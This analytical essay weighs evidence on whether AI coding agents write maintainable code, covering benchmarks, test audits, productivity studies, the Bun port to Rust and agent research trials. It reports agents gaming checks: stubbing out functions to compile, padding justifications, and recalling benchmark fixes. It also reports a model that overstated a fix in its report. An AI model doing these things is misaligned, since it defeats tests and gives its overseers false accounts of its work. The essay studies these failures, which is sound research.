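The best predictor in the code of which tasks went wrong was a change in how a rewritten function checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version fills in an empty value and continues, and the existing tests pass with both. Where the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high. But a language model acting as judge traced only about a fifth of the failures in these cases to the changed behaviour itself, so most of the effect remains unexplained.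 Standard measures of complexity, such as the number of branches in the rewritten functions, did not predict which tasks went wrong.

The comparison may also favour the human code for reasons other than maintainability. The hidden tests come from the real project, which contained the human functions, so a test can depend on how those functions handle errors even if the issue never mentions it. The real project's code may also have been in the models' training data, which would make it more familiar to them. A useful control would be to have a second programmer rewrite the same functions. If agents also did worse with that version, the cause would be that the code was unfamiliar rather than that an agent wrote it.

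CodeThread could support the data view in practice, because its second step needs no human judge. A developer could reward a solution according to how often agents succeed in making a later change to it. This is close to the grader needed for the subscription company's schema, where the later change would be the hospital group's contract. Such grading would multiply the number of attempts per task and would work only where someone has a realistic later change to test. CodeThread also left the agent few design decisions, because people had already chosen the functions' names and inputs.

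A maintainer's acceptance doesn't guarantee that a change works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-measured 30 agent-written changes that projects had merged as performance improvements. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Tests came with 28 of the changes, and the study also ran them on the old code. In 17 cases they passed there too, so they could not have shown that the change worked. Studies of what happens after a merge have mixed results. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for merged agent pull requests as for human ones, while *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people.

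### What faulty tests do to high scores

METR's study concerns bad code that passes the tests, but tests can also reject good code, as Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour missing from the description.

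These faults affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If passing them required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. Kadam's table of scores reported by AI companies lists Claude Fable 5 at 95%. At that score, it failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones.

The model may have guessed from the surrounding code what some of those tests required, but memory is another likely explanation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions.

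OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents then investigated. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 of them broken. In a review by software engineers, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken.

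A model that scores 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro fails 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. For 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault engineers chose most often was weak tests, which make a task easier by letting incomplete fixes pass. Faulty tests can therefore raise or lower a score, and no fixed correction will recover the true score.

The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to criticise SWE-bench Verified, since memorising a benchmark can inflate the scores of rivals' models. But OpenAI reported the same problem in its own model, and the later audit contradicted OpenAI's recommendation.

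The audits weaken an argument on each side of the dispute. Supporters of the data view cannot use a score of 95% as evidence that bug fixing is almost solved, because models may have recalled some of the fixes. Many of the tasks that models still fail reject correct answers, so these failures do not support the opposing claim that learning methods have reached a limit.

METR's study assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. METR checked 31 failed solutions to 27 issues and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. The sample was small and not random, however, and OpenAI's figures suggest that tests may reject valid fixes more often than that. Counting such fixes would somewhat narrow the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate.

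### Whether newer models write code that maintainers would accept

*FrontierCode*, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tests models from 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The maintainers turned their standards into a checklist. Tests, automatic checks and a language model then grade each solution against it. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", an item whose failure would lead a maintainer to refuse to merge the change.

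In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Because each set contains the next, these figures imply scores of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. The model could therefore produce good-quality code, but how often it did so depended heavily on the task.

*FrontierCode* also gives some evidence on prompting, because its instructions include each project's rules for testing, formatting and style. Agents still scored low on the hardest tasks, which shows that these written rules are not enough. The agents had only one attempt, so the benchmark does not show how much a reviewer's comments would help.

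One task requires a helper function that prints every warning in the program. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the helper sends its text, the first line will go there without the others. This is a small version of the mistake in the subscription company's schema. The maintainer had classed bypassing the helper as a blocker, so the solution scored zero. A more lenient maintainer might have accepted it with a comment.

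Scores have since risen. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the hardest 100 tasks in October 2026, 20 points above Opus 4.8's score in June. The two scores are not strictly comparable because they come from different versions of the benchmark. Version 1.1 gives a score of zero to any run that looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

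The rise in *FrontierCode* scores also doesn't prove that the gap METR found is closing. The score combines correctness with quality, so it can go up because agents fix more issues, even if maintainers would still object to the same share of working solutions. To find out, someone would have to repeat METR's comparison of test results and maintainers' judgments of the same code, using models from 2026.

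*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks at the level of a staff engineer (a senior grade at many technology companies), shows a similar jump. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, compared with 32.2% for Fable 5.1 and 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra. With three attempts per task, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 7 points if the attempts are independent, and about 13 if all three attempts at a task always have the same result. The 20-point rise from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is statistically significant in both cases.

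The tasks also test what an agent tells people about its work, and one serious omission or unsupported claim fails the attempt. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but failed because it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known labelling problems remained. A manager who relied on that report would have made decisions based on false information.

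These gains fit the data view better than the algorithms view, because models got better at meeting maintainers' standards and at senior engineers' tasks without learning on the job at any of those organisations. One way developers could have achieved this is by rewarding code quality in training, as Xiaomi did. But as with computer use, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better data and how much from better methods.

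Further progress of this kind needs graders that can tell good code from bad, and language models are still poor at part of that job. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had models review solutions, some correct and some wrong. It rates each reviewer by a measure called Youden's J:

J = 1 − share of wrong solutions accepted − share of correct solutions rejected

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the code scores 0.

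| Reviewer | Wrong solutions accepted (%) | Correct solutions rejected (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 | 0.01 |

The Claude models accepted most of the solutions they reviewed. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, but it rejected correct and wrong solutions at almost the same rate. Anthropic's newer model did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI's newer model did not. The Qwen Team's graders, which compared several candidate programs, picked the best one far more often than chance, so models may be more useful for ranking solutions than for deciding whether a single one is right.

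Where models cannot judge code, AI developers can pay maintainers to write down their standards. A *FrontierCode* task takes about as much work as one of Mechanize's, so ten thousand of them would take about 200 person-years and cost about $40 million at $100 an hour. A leading AI company could afford that. More data could therefore realistically help models meet standards that an experienced maintainer can turn into a checklist. It would help much less with designs whose faults appear only later, such as the single "plan" column.

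## Evidence from agents in daily use

Benchmarks such as *FrontierCode* give every agent the same tasks. In daily use, people choose which tasks to hand over, correct the agent as it works and deal with the code afterward. Records of daily use therefore better show what agents contribute to real projects. But they make it harder to find out why agents fail, because people tend to give agents work they think agents will do well.

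### Agents' changes in public repositories

*Not All Agents Are Equal* compared 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people. All were made between December 2024 and July 2025 in public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. As a control, the study took human pull requests only from the 810 repositories that also contained agent pull requests, and limited how many came from any one repository. It then tracked merged pull requests for 90 days.

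| Author | Pull requests | Merged (%) | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days (%) | Odds ratio against people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83 | 63 | 6.1 | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59 | 495 | 10.5 | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65 | 96 | 11.4 | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43 | 76 | 12.5 | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
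| Devin | 4,827 | 54 | 61 | 14.5 | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |
| People | 4,027 | 76 | 52 | 11.5 | |

An odds ratio below 1 means that projects reverted the agent's changes less often than people's. Only Codex and Devin have revert rates that clearly differ from people's, one lower and one higher. Agents also differ widely in how often they write a password or key directly into the code. The study found signs of this in 0.5% of Codex's changes, 2.2% of people's and 3.3% of Claude Code's.

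Most other differences between agents' changes and people's were small. The study measures them with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random agent change scores higher than a random human one, minus the chance that it scores lower. For suspicious security patterns per line, delta was negligible, between −0.03 and +0.05, for every agent that differed from people.

The largest advantage for an agent is probably an artefact of how follow-up work was scored. The score divides the number of later commits to one file by the size of the whole change. Claude Code's median score was 0.5, against 5.3 for people (a delta of −0.33), which suggests its work needed far less follow-up per line changed. But its changes were also about ten times as large as people's, and the difference in the number of later commits, not divided by size, was negligible.

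The low revert rate for Codex is also hard to interpret. The 810 shared repositories contained only 9,750 agent changes, while the revert figure for Codex covers 17,756, so at least 8,000 of Codex's changes came from repositories with no human changes to compare. Nobody assigned tasks to agents at random, and people may have used the agents differently. Review records exist for 51% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5% of Codex's.

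The differences between agents could come from their training or equally from the tasks users chose. If they came from training, they would slightly favour the data view, because all five products rely on broadly similar learning methods. The study shows that an average over "AI-written code" hides large differences between agents, and that agent code did not cause a surge of repairs within 90 days. A 90-day window would have missed the fault in the subscription company's schema, which took two years to appear.

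### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

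Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to adjust for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. Two other methods, which compare developers only with coworkers who had not yet started using AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but the estimates vary enough that the size of the effect is uncertain.

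The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra work was not just the old work split into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure would miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes grew faster than other work, and the data does not show whether they fixed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

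AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This gap would follow from Naur's argument, since old code depends more on reasons that nobody wrote down, and it suggests that agents struggle to pick up local knowledge. But the company's old core is written in the programming language Ruby and its newer services are in TypeScript, Python and Go, so He and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the code's age from that of the technology.

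The gain also grew with each developer's accumulated use. Use may not have caused the gain, since the models improved over the same months and productive developers may have used AI more. If it did, people probably did much of the learning, by finding out what to delegate and how to ask for it, because using a coding agent does not normally change the model's weights. That would fit Patel's complaint that models do not improve on the job as employees do.

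### Whether judgement is now the bottleneck

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

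Human review of code has declined unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of merged changes without such traces, the same share as before coding agents came into use. The rate for AI changes was typically 8 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people rather than a general habit of merging AI code without review. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, from an already low rate of about 50% in early 2024.

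A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked further along the process. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A simple formula shows how this can happen even if the extra code is good. If coding takes up a share s of the work and becomes k times as fast, while everything else stays the same, then:

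overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If a 180% increase in coding activity means that coding is 2.8 times as fast (k = 2.8), and a 30% rise in releases means that the whole process is 1.3 times as fast, then coding is about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise output to only 1.56 times its original level, and further gains would have to come from deciding what to build, reviewing it and coordinating its release. This is only an illustration, because activity is not the same as speed, and the 180% is the top of a range that may not describe the same projects as the 30%.

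Both studies therefore suggest that human attention now limits output more than typing code does. This does not prove that agents lack the judgement to take over the remaining work. A company may keep a person in charge because someone has to answer for mistakes, or because it has not yet reorganised. The company in He and colleagues' study handed much of its review to machines, but reverts are too crude a measure to show whether the machines reviewed as well as people had.

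### Trials of whether AI saves time

Older evidence on speed, now mainly of historical interest, comes from a randomised trial at METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush et al. (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. With the tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). He et al. note that the small gain they found in old repositories is consistent with this slowdown.

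In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, point to a modest gain:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people who expected AI to save them a lot of time. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured.

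The first trial had a similar problem. A participant explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they submitted neatly scoped tasks and left out large open-ended ones. That omission is serious for this dispute because the two sides disagree most about open-ended work.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, about how AI had changed the value of their work rather than its speed. The two can differ because AI leads people to do things they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as building a dashboard for their data. The median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt figures of that size, and its first trial had shown that developers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

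### What the AI companies report about themselves

AI companies can see more of their agents' work than anyone else, but outsiders cannot check what they report. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Such models often approve faulty code, so their ratings of who led a project also need checking.

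According to an OpenAI figure reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The figure leaves out tasks that failed, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. It also doesn't show what the help consisted of. If people mostly supplied a missing password or a fact about the company, neither better training data nor better learning would have been needed. But if they had to point out that the whole approach was wrong, they were supplying judgement.

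Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues give another reason for caution in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page document it published about the models doesn't mention this.

### Porting Bun, with a program to copy

Individual projects show more clearly what people and agents each contributed. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves at the right moment, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how coding agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026.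 The agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product.

Sumner made the main decisions himself. He chose to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and to keep the structure close enough to the original that his team would recognise the new code. He spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to the translation and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at a time.

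Sumner also had to intervene when the process went wrong. Some agents, told to make the code compile, replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He also noticed agents writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds, and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. An experienced engineer can state this kind of rule only after seeing what has gone wrong.

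The agents had an unusually good way of checking their work. Bun's tests contain more than a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could use them to compare the new version with the old. By the end, all the tests passed on six platforms. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

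Even so, the tests missed 19 faults that Sumner's team later found and fixed. In one, the old Zig code added a file to a list inside a safety check, and the new Rust line looked almost identical. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent removes them from the version that users receive, so the file never reached the list.

The new version works in practice. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found signs that it was running on the unreleased version of Bun, as Sumner had said. He was struck by the trial runs and hostile reviews that Sumner had designed, and described the port as "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* likewise stresses the preparation that came before any code.

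This was close to the "replication training" that Mechanize's founders had proposed, and the old program already defined nearly everything Bun should do.

### Research questions with no program to copy

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a task with no such reference. They took the central research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model's data has changed since training. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on each question, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

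The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Most of the 12 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled those the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and then argued that no such method could work, which the expert reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

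Telling the agents what to do differently did not solve the problem. After trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues added instructions to explore for longer, which the agents acknowledged but later ignored. Many AI reviews of the agents' drafts also raised much the same objections as the human experts did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach.

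The experiment is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and most of the failures recurred, although this agent did find a realistic dataset and used up its budget too quickly instead of too slowly. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research.

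### Why both camps can explain the contrast

The two cases differ in more than whether there was something to copy:

| | Bun port | Research projects |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5, pre-release | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Starting point | A complete working program | A research question |
| Feedback during the work | Over a million test checks, AI reviewers and an expert engineer | Experimental results and AI reviewers |
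| Human involvement | Sumner designed and watched the process for 11 days | Three interventions: a software repair, a longer deadline and a request for clearer writing |
| Cost of model use | About $165,000 | Under $3,000 each |
| Outcome | In use, with 19 known faults since fixed | Both rejected |

A stronger model with an expert in charge might have done better at the research, so the contrast does not show that the missing reference caused the failure. But it does fit a wider pattern, since the same research group had earlier seen an older Claude model in a similar set-up build and release an iPhone app on its own.

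A supporter of the data view would say that existing code gives models ample practice at translation and debugging, while records of researchers abandoning a bad approach are rare. The AI reviews might help fill that gap. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models are better at recognising poor research than at avoiding producing it, developers could use the models' verdicts as rewards in RL. But both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

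Training data could plausibly explain the unspent budgets too. Kirgis and colleagues think models learn from human writing how long work takes, and so have a poor sense of what an agent can do in an hour. Training on long projects with real budgets might correct this.

A supporter of the algorithms view would point out that the port required almost no learning during the work. When the task did require learning something new, such as what a long comment signifies, Sumner learned it and wrote it into the instructions. The research agents had to learn from their own failed experiments, and they did this badly even with the results and reviews in front of them. Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar result from a simpler setting, an Epoch AI test in which Claude Opus 4.8 and two other leading models kept notes on a complex board game over 30 attempts and did not improve.

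Watching agents work can't rule out either account. Suppose the subscription company's agent again proposes a single "plan" column a month after an engineer corrected it. Its training data may have included too few schemas that failed years later. The data may have included plenty, but the agent couldn't apply the lesson to a new product. Or the correction may never have reached the agent, because nobody saved it where the next session would load it. The repository contains the same column in all three cases, so telling them apart would require changing the training data, the learning method or the saved notes while leaving the other two alone.

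Progress over time is just as ambiguous. He and colleagues tried to measure how much each of three new Claude models had raised developers' output. As a check, they tested an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model came out. The invented release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, because output was rising throughout the period. Even a clear jump after a real release would not have shown how much came from better data and how much from better methods.

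## Past progress, spending and forecasts

Researchers have also tried to estimate how much different factors contributed to AI progress as a whole, using results from hundreds of models. They first subtract the effect of more computing power. If this year's model matches last year's best with a sixth of the computing power in training, something else must have improved. Researchers usually call this remainder "algorithmic progress", although it includes better data as well as better methods.

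### How fast the need for computing power falls

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, with Besiroglu and Erdil among its co-authors. It found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a newer estimate. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, for each model. They assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of F, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

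C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing power helps, and b measures the quality of everything else. To estimate k, the group compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data, and got about 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for the same capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

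This calculation cannot separate a better learning method from a better training set, because b covers both. The result also depends heavily on k. Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 models give a factor of 20.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, takes a simpler approach. It finds the models that reached each capability level with the least computing power, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, but individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. In the comments, a reader blamed the high figures on two inefficient models. Leaving both out still gave a median of 16 and an average of 44, so the reader withdrew the objection. The wide spread across levels is still a good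 reason to distrust any single figure.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these and other estimates and gives its author's best guess, which also covers the training stages after pretraining.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study led by Ho | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
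| MIRI, overall expectation | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

MIRI's figure measures how fast other developers catch up with a capability that some model already has. They can do this partly by using the stronger model to write training examples for a smaller one. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Developers can't copy an ability that no model has yet, such as choosing a database schema that will last for years, so catch-up rates are a poor guide to how soon agents will acquire it.

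Epoch AI also doubts that new algorithms alone could produce such rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's training about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Yet the two designs are not very different. Better data could explain much of the gain, and a few inventions that help more as models grow could explain some of it.

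### Separating data from methods

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 is far better than Meta's older Llama 2, though their architectures and training set-ups are almost the same. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's larger training set, which is aimed much more closely at the skills that benchmarks measure. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training an old and a new model design on both old and new data, with the same computing power each time.

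Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author later ran a similar experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. The table shows how much less computing power a model needed to match the 2019 result. The last figure follows from their estimate that the combined gain averaged 1.57-fold a year (1.57⁶ ≈ 15).

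| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Fall in computing power needed |
|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0-fold |
| Model design and training recipe only | 3.7-fold |
| Both | about 15-fold |

The gains from the two improvements overlap, since fully independent gains would have multiplied to about 44-fold. If both separate figures start from the 2019 versions, new data gives a 12-fold gain when added first and about a fourfold gain when added second. The new recipe gives a 3.7-fold gain when added first and only 1.25-fold when added second, so data matters more in either order. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding the two separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but that check used a smaller computing budget and only one run per combination.

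The choice of tests also affects what counts as better data. The Pile, which includes GitHub code and scientific papers, did worse than an earlier collection of web pages popular on Reddit, but it might have done better on a programming test. The experiment also left out RL, expert demonstrations and text written by models, which are the kinds of data that AI companies now pay for.

Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room for both mediocre and good text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia training runs that each used roughly 5,000 times as much computing power as Patel and Han's largest. Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens from different collections, and average scores ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the collection. That gap is wider than the gain from the new architecture the paper proposes.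 The choice of data therefore still mattered at that size, though leading models are much larger.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give methods much more of the credit. They set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for the years from 2012 to 2023. In small language models, all the improvements they tested together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. However, the advantage of the transformer over the older LSTM design grew with the computing budget. Extending that trend to the budgets of 2023, they estimate three gains:

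- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early form of the transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data
- 2.6-fold from other improvements

These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data could account for some of the rest, since the group did not compare datasets, but Fogelson stresses that they do not claim it must. The second gain is hard to classify as data or method, because the better balance meant training on more data than developers had thought worthwhile. The largest gain is uncertain because, as Epoch AI notes, the experiments were tiny and the estimate extends their trend by about five orders of magnitude.

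The two studies conflict less than they seem. The transformer appeared in 2017, before the period Patel and Han studied. Gundlach and colleagues also measured how well models predict text, which is a poor way to compare training sets because the score depends on which text the model predicts. Together, the studies suggest that the transformer brought a very large gain before 2019 and that, at least in small models, better data brought most of the gains in pretraining after that.

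### How this history bears on the dispute

If data drove most recent progress, supporters of the data view can argue that present methods keep improving when developers train models on better data. But in Patel and Han's experiment, better data mostly meant better selection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Selection can raise the quality of training data, but it cannot add the sales team's conversations about the hospital group if nobody recorded them. The archive is also finite, so the gains from filtering it must eventually run out.

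Millidge draws the opposite lesson from the same history. The need for so much specially prepared data reminded him of expert systems and has led him to expect human-level AI somewhat later. *Physics of Language Models* reports that models that had read a fact a hundred times in the same words often could not answer questions about it, but could after reading it in varied wording. Those who see mainly a data problem could cite this result because a developer can solve it by rewriting the data, and those who see mainly an algorithms problem could cite it because a person would not need the rewrites.

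Forethought also argues that companies have so far improved data mainly by extracting knowledge people already have, through filtering, expert demonstrations and copies of existing software. Once models surpass the best people, developers will have to create better examples from scratch, which is harder. This limit matters less for automating software engineering, because an agent only has to match good engineers, and companies can still hire them as teachers.

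### What companies pay for environments and demonstrations

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on training data. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that sell environments. The FAQ cites a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on all kinds of data is in the billions of dollars.

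Some environments are simple. SemiAnalysis reports that more than 35 companies had started selling environments, and that some hired overseas developers to copy the interfaces of websites such as Uber Eats. A copy often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds to train an agent that uses websites. At that price, 500 copies would have cost $10 million, or 1% of the sum that Anthropic reportedly discussed.

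Recordings of skilled work are another product. According to Forethought, OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for its "Project Mercury". Scale AI, which once relied on large numbers of casual workers to label data, has moved towards using qualified specialists.

Maths and coding environments came first, but Barber and Denain found growing demand for environments that cover office work, such as filing reports or using Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. Their interviewees worried most about models that trick the grader. Suppliers also struggled to maintain quality as they hired more people to build tasks.

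### The supply of tasks, and how much AI builds

Developers now have plenty of ordinary bug-fixing tasks for training models. SWE-rebench V2, an open collection, has more than 120,000 tasks, and the developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 reported about 10,000 environments. The training experiments described earlier produced measurable gains with between 512 and 7,500 tasks. If 55% of the tasks in SWE-rebench V2 contain a test that rejects good fixes, as the audit of SWE-Gym suggests, about 54,000 would still be free of that fault, though developers may struggle to identify them.

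AI also builds many tasks itself. Agents made the 5,545 tasks in *CodeMidas*, and Meta's self-play model generated its own bugs. Mechanize uses AI for part of its work, although Erdil does not trust models to design good tasks alone. In the company's 2025 essay on cheap tasks, Erdil and colleagues write that a program can generate many more tasks for the same effort, but that these tasks are less varied and their rewards are less informative.

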